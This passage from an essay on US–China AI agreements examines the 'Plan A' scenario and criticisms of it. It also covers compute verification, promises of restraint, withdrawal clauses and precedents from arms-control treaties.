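The last two rows come from Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique by a research organisation sympathetic to the plan. Other countries hold the remaining 45% of compute in 2040 and 12% of the reserve. They also get data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth.

Plan A addresses the conflict over compute by allowing a lot of it while restricting how anyone may use it. Total compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. This growth makes secret projects relatively weaker. The plan assumes that inspectors miss 1.5% of existing chips, which would be only about 0.015% of the total after a hundredfold increase.

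The same growth makes an open breakout more dangerous. Forethought cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, about five times as fast. If the deal broke down in 2033, the explosion would be 25 times as fast as without the deal. If it broke down in 2040, the explosion would be about 600 times as fast, so a process that would have taken a year could finish within a day.

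Each country deters this by putting its data centres where the other can destroy them. The United States builds in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China builds in Canada. The chips also stop working unless the rival keeps sending an encrypted message. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that he wanted new data centres destroyed if the deal failed, so that both countries would return roughly to where they had started.

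That return would reassure the United States but weaken China's threat to retaliate. Before any destruction, China would have 20 units of compute for every 35 American ones, or 36% of the two countries' total. Destruction would leave only the stored chips and reduce China's share to 9%. If the United States cheated, China would have to destroy much of its own economy's computing power and end up further behind. Forethought doubts that either government would carry out the destruction, since the fear of AI that made them sign might have faded by then. It would rather governments restrict chip production first and let software improve slowly, because adding data centres later is easier than demolishing them.

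Forethought also worries about a concession in Plan A that would bring China close to the American level in both compute and algorithms. If the deal then collapsed, China would be much more likely to win the race than it is now.

The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes a different objection, that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for AI systems to learn on the job. Chinese regulators approve it and American ones object, so the U.S. president and Xi shout at each other over the phone until both ban it. The essay doubts that governments would give each other such power over their economies on these terms. It also questions whether China would want a deal, given its strength in manufacturing and the small gap between the two countries' models. A reply from the plan's side concedes that this would weaken China's motive, but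 argues that it would give the United States more reason to want a deal.

Plan A's authors don't expect it to happen. They put the chance of something like it at 5–20%, according to Rodriguez and Cox, while Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* gives a range of 3–15% for individual authors. Friedman also reports that they see a 48% chance of the agreement collapsing or being seriously impaired within ten years, which is about 6% a year if the risk is constant.

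### Checking compliance without exposing secrets

Plan A depends on inspections that both armies would have to tolerate. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) notes that an AI agreement's political feasibility can depend on whether states can verify compliance. The price of monitoring equipment is a smaller problem than what the equipment might reveal. Kokotajlo's team thinks the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre.

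One solution is to leave inspectors fewer secrets to learn. Plan A would make companies publish how they train their models, so inspecting a research cluster would reveal little that was not already public. The leader would lose most from this because it has more to publish. Conversations with customers are meant to stay private, but the guarantees are weak, according to the essay on Plan A. Monitors could read most traffic in the data centres, and only about 100,000 H100-equivalent chips worldwide could run with a full guarantee that nobody stored the conversations. Militaries would be reluctant to plan operations on any other chips.

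An alternative to open access is a device that reports only whether a rule has been broken. The factory sensor under the INF Treaty worked this way. An equivalent for AI might confirm that a training run had stayed below the compute ceiling and reveal nothing else about the model. This would protect military secrets far better, but each side would suspect the other of tampering with the device or hiding a spying tool in it. Forethought adds that a state trying to cheat could set millions of expert-level AI systems to look for weaknesses in the device. Astral Codex Ten expects suitable equipment to take one or two years to develop.

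Governments could begin with cooperation that exposes fewer secrets. Singer suggests that the United States and China compare methods for testing models, such as how to organise a team that tries to make a model misbehave. They would not share specialised biological knowledge or the prompts they use to extract sensitive data. This would serve both countries' interest in preventing misuse, though it would not limit anyone's AI.

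### Promising not to exploit a lead

Even with perfect verification, China would not know what the United States would do with a large lead. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider how the United States could promise not to threaten other countries' survival if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lasting ability to get its way by any form of power. The promise would address China's most basic security interest and might prevent a desperate attack on American AI projects. The United States would give up the option of crushing its rivals, which Patell and Guest consider worthwhile to avoid a war between great powers.

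The promise could work even if China doesn't fully believe it. Suppose China sees a 40% chance that such an advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would get it if it is, and a 50% chance that the United States would then use it to destroy China. The combined danger is 10%. If American assurances cut the last figure to 20%, the danger falls to 4%, which might be low enough for China to decide that an attack isn't worth the risk.

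Patell and Guest discuss two kinds of assurance. A costly signal means a government would lose something by breaking its promise, for example because it has publicly staked its reputation on keeping it. A foreclosure guarantee makes breaking the promise difficult or impossible. Their options include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that guide AI models, and using hardware that stops systems from having certain capabilities. A promise would also have to cover companies, since Chinese military researchers have treated Google DeepMind's abilities as part of American state power.

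Costly signals are less credible when a state could gain a great deal by breaking its promise. If breaking a promise of restraint would lose the United States 10 units of value in reputation but gain it 100, an aggressive government could behave well until it had the advantage and then attack. A sincere president might also be followed by an aggressive one, or change once domination became possible. Patell and Guest accept that credible restraint is difficult if everyone knows the United States will get such an advantage, but they think it is more feasible when, more realistically, this is uncertain.

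Under a more ambitious pledge, states would agree, before anyone knew who would win the AI race, that the winner must leave each of the others a fixed share of power and resources. A sure 20% share and a 20% chance of everything are equal on average, but a government would probably prefer the sure share, because having five times as much is unlikely to be five times as good. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that winning might be worth at most 1.5 times as much as a secure place in an agreement. On that assumption, a 20% chance of winning is worth 0.3, compared with 1 for the sure share.

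The leading state is harder to persuade. As in Aarne and Petrie's model, a state that was very likely to win would refuse an equal division unless it feared the damage a race could do. It might accept a larger share, but the two sides may disagree about their chances of winning. If the United States thinks it has an 80% chance and China thinks its own chance is 40%, shares that matched both beliefs would add up to 120%. The pledge also has to hold after one side wins, when the loser may have no means of enforcing it.

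### The right to leave

A state that can't be sure an agreement will keep serving its security may still join if it can leave. Finke's survey of treaty endings found that the agreements' provisions for ending mainly covered what happens when one member wants to leave. None specified conditions for ending the limits because the danger had passed.

| Agreement | Notice needed to leave |
|---|---|
| New START, Biological Weapons Convention, Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months |
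| Finke's proposal for AI | 4 months |
| START | 6 months |
| Paris Agreement, draft by Scher and colleagues | 12 months |
| Washington Naval Treaty | 2 years |

If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause. That would make the agreement firmer, but it would also bind a member whose security had worsened for some other reason. Exit clauses can also cause disputes. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, reversed it, and withdrew again in 2003. Many treaty members still don't recognise the withdrawal.

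Finke would also limit the agreement's first term to five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the ceiling, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members couldn't agree on conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Finke borrows the idea of settling details later from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed countries to research before they agreed on any cuts. Because AI develops much faster, his version would impose the limits at once and postpone only the conditions for lifting them.

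A fixed term reassures a leader that fears losing its advantage for good and a laggard that fears permanent inferiority. But it gives the other members less certainty, because when the five years end, whichever of the states the agreement needs would do best without a deal can demand better terms for an extension. Finke suggests that approval from a chosen group of members might be enough to move to the next phase, but the United States and China would presumably both insist on belonging to that group. Five years is also a long time to enforce a pause. In Gan's illustrative model, a pause holds for less than 19 months.

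### Terms with a record

States have tried most of these terms in some form, though never to limit frontier AI.

| Term | Closest precedent | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Technology under inspection | Civilian nuclear technology under the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Most members complied, but some pursued weapons |
| Payment for joining | Montreal Protocol fund | China and India joined |
| Staged benefits | North Korea's promised reactors, 1994 | The benefits came late and the deal failed |
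| Unequal ratio | Washington Naval Treaty | Lasted almost 15 years |
| Equal limits | New START | Lasted 15 years |
| Inspection that hides designs | INF Treaty sensor | Helped both sides accept inspections |
| Leaving oneself open to retaliation | ABM Treaty | Lasted 30 years |
| Promise by a stronger state not to attack | Budapest Memorandum | Russia broke it in 2014 |
| Winner shares power after a technological race | None | Exists only on paper |

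The ABM Treaty is an imperfect precedent for Plan A's exposed data centres. Radar and satellites could detect incoming missiles, but experts might argue for days about whether an AI project had crossed a dangerous line. The treaty also let each country keep control of its own weapons, and it didn't require either to build the most valuable part of its economy within the other's reach.

The Budapest Memorandum is a closer precedent for promises about a decisive lead, and it is discouraging. Ukraine gave up warheads it could not easily replace in return for assurances that nobody had to enforce. China would be in a similar position if it accepted permanent limits on compute in exchange for an American promise of restraint, except that it would keep its nuclear weapons. It would therefore have good reason to ask for assurances that protect those weapons before accepting less compute.
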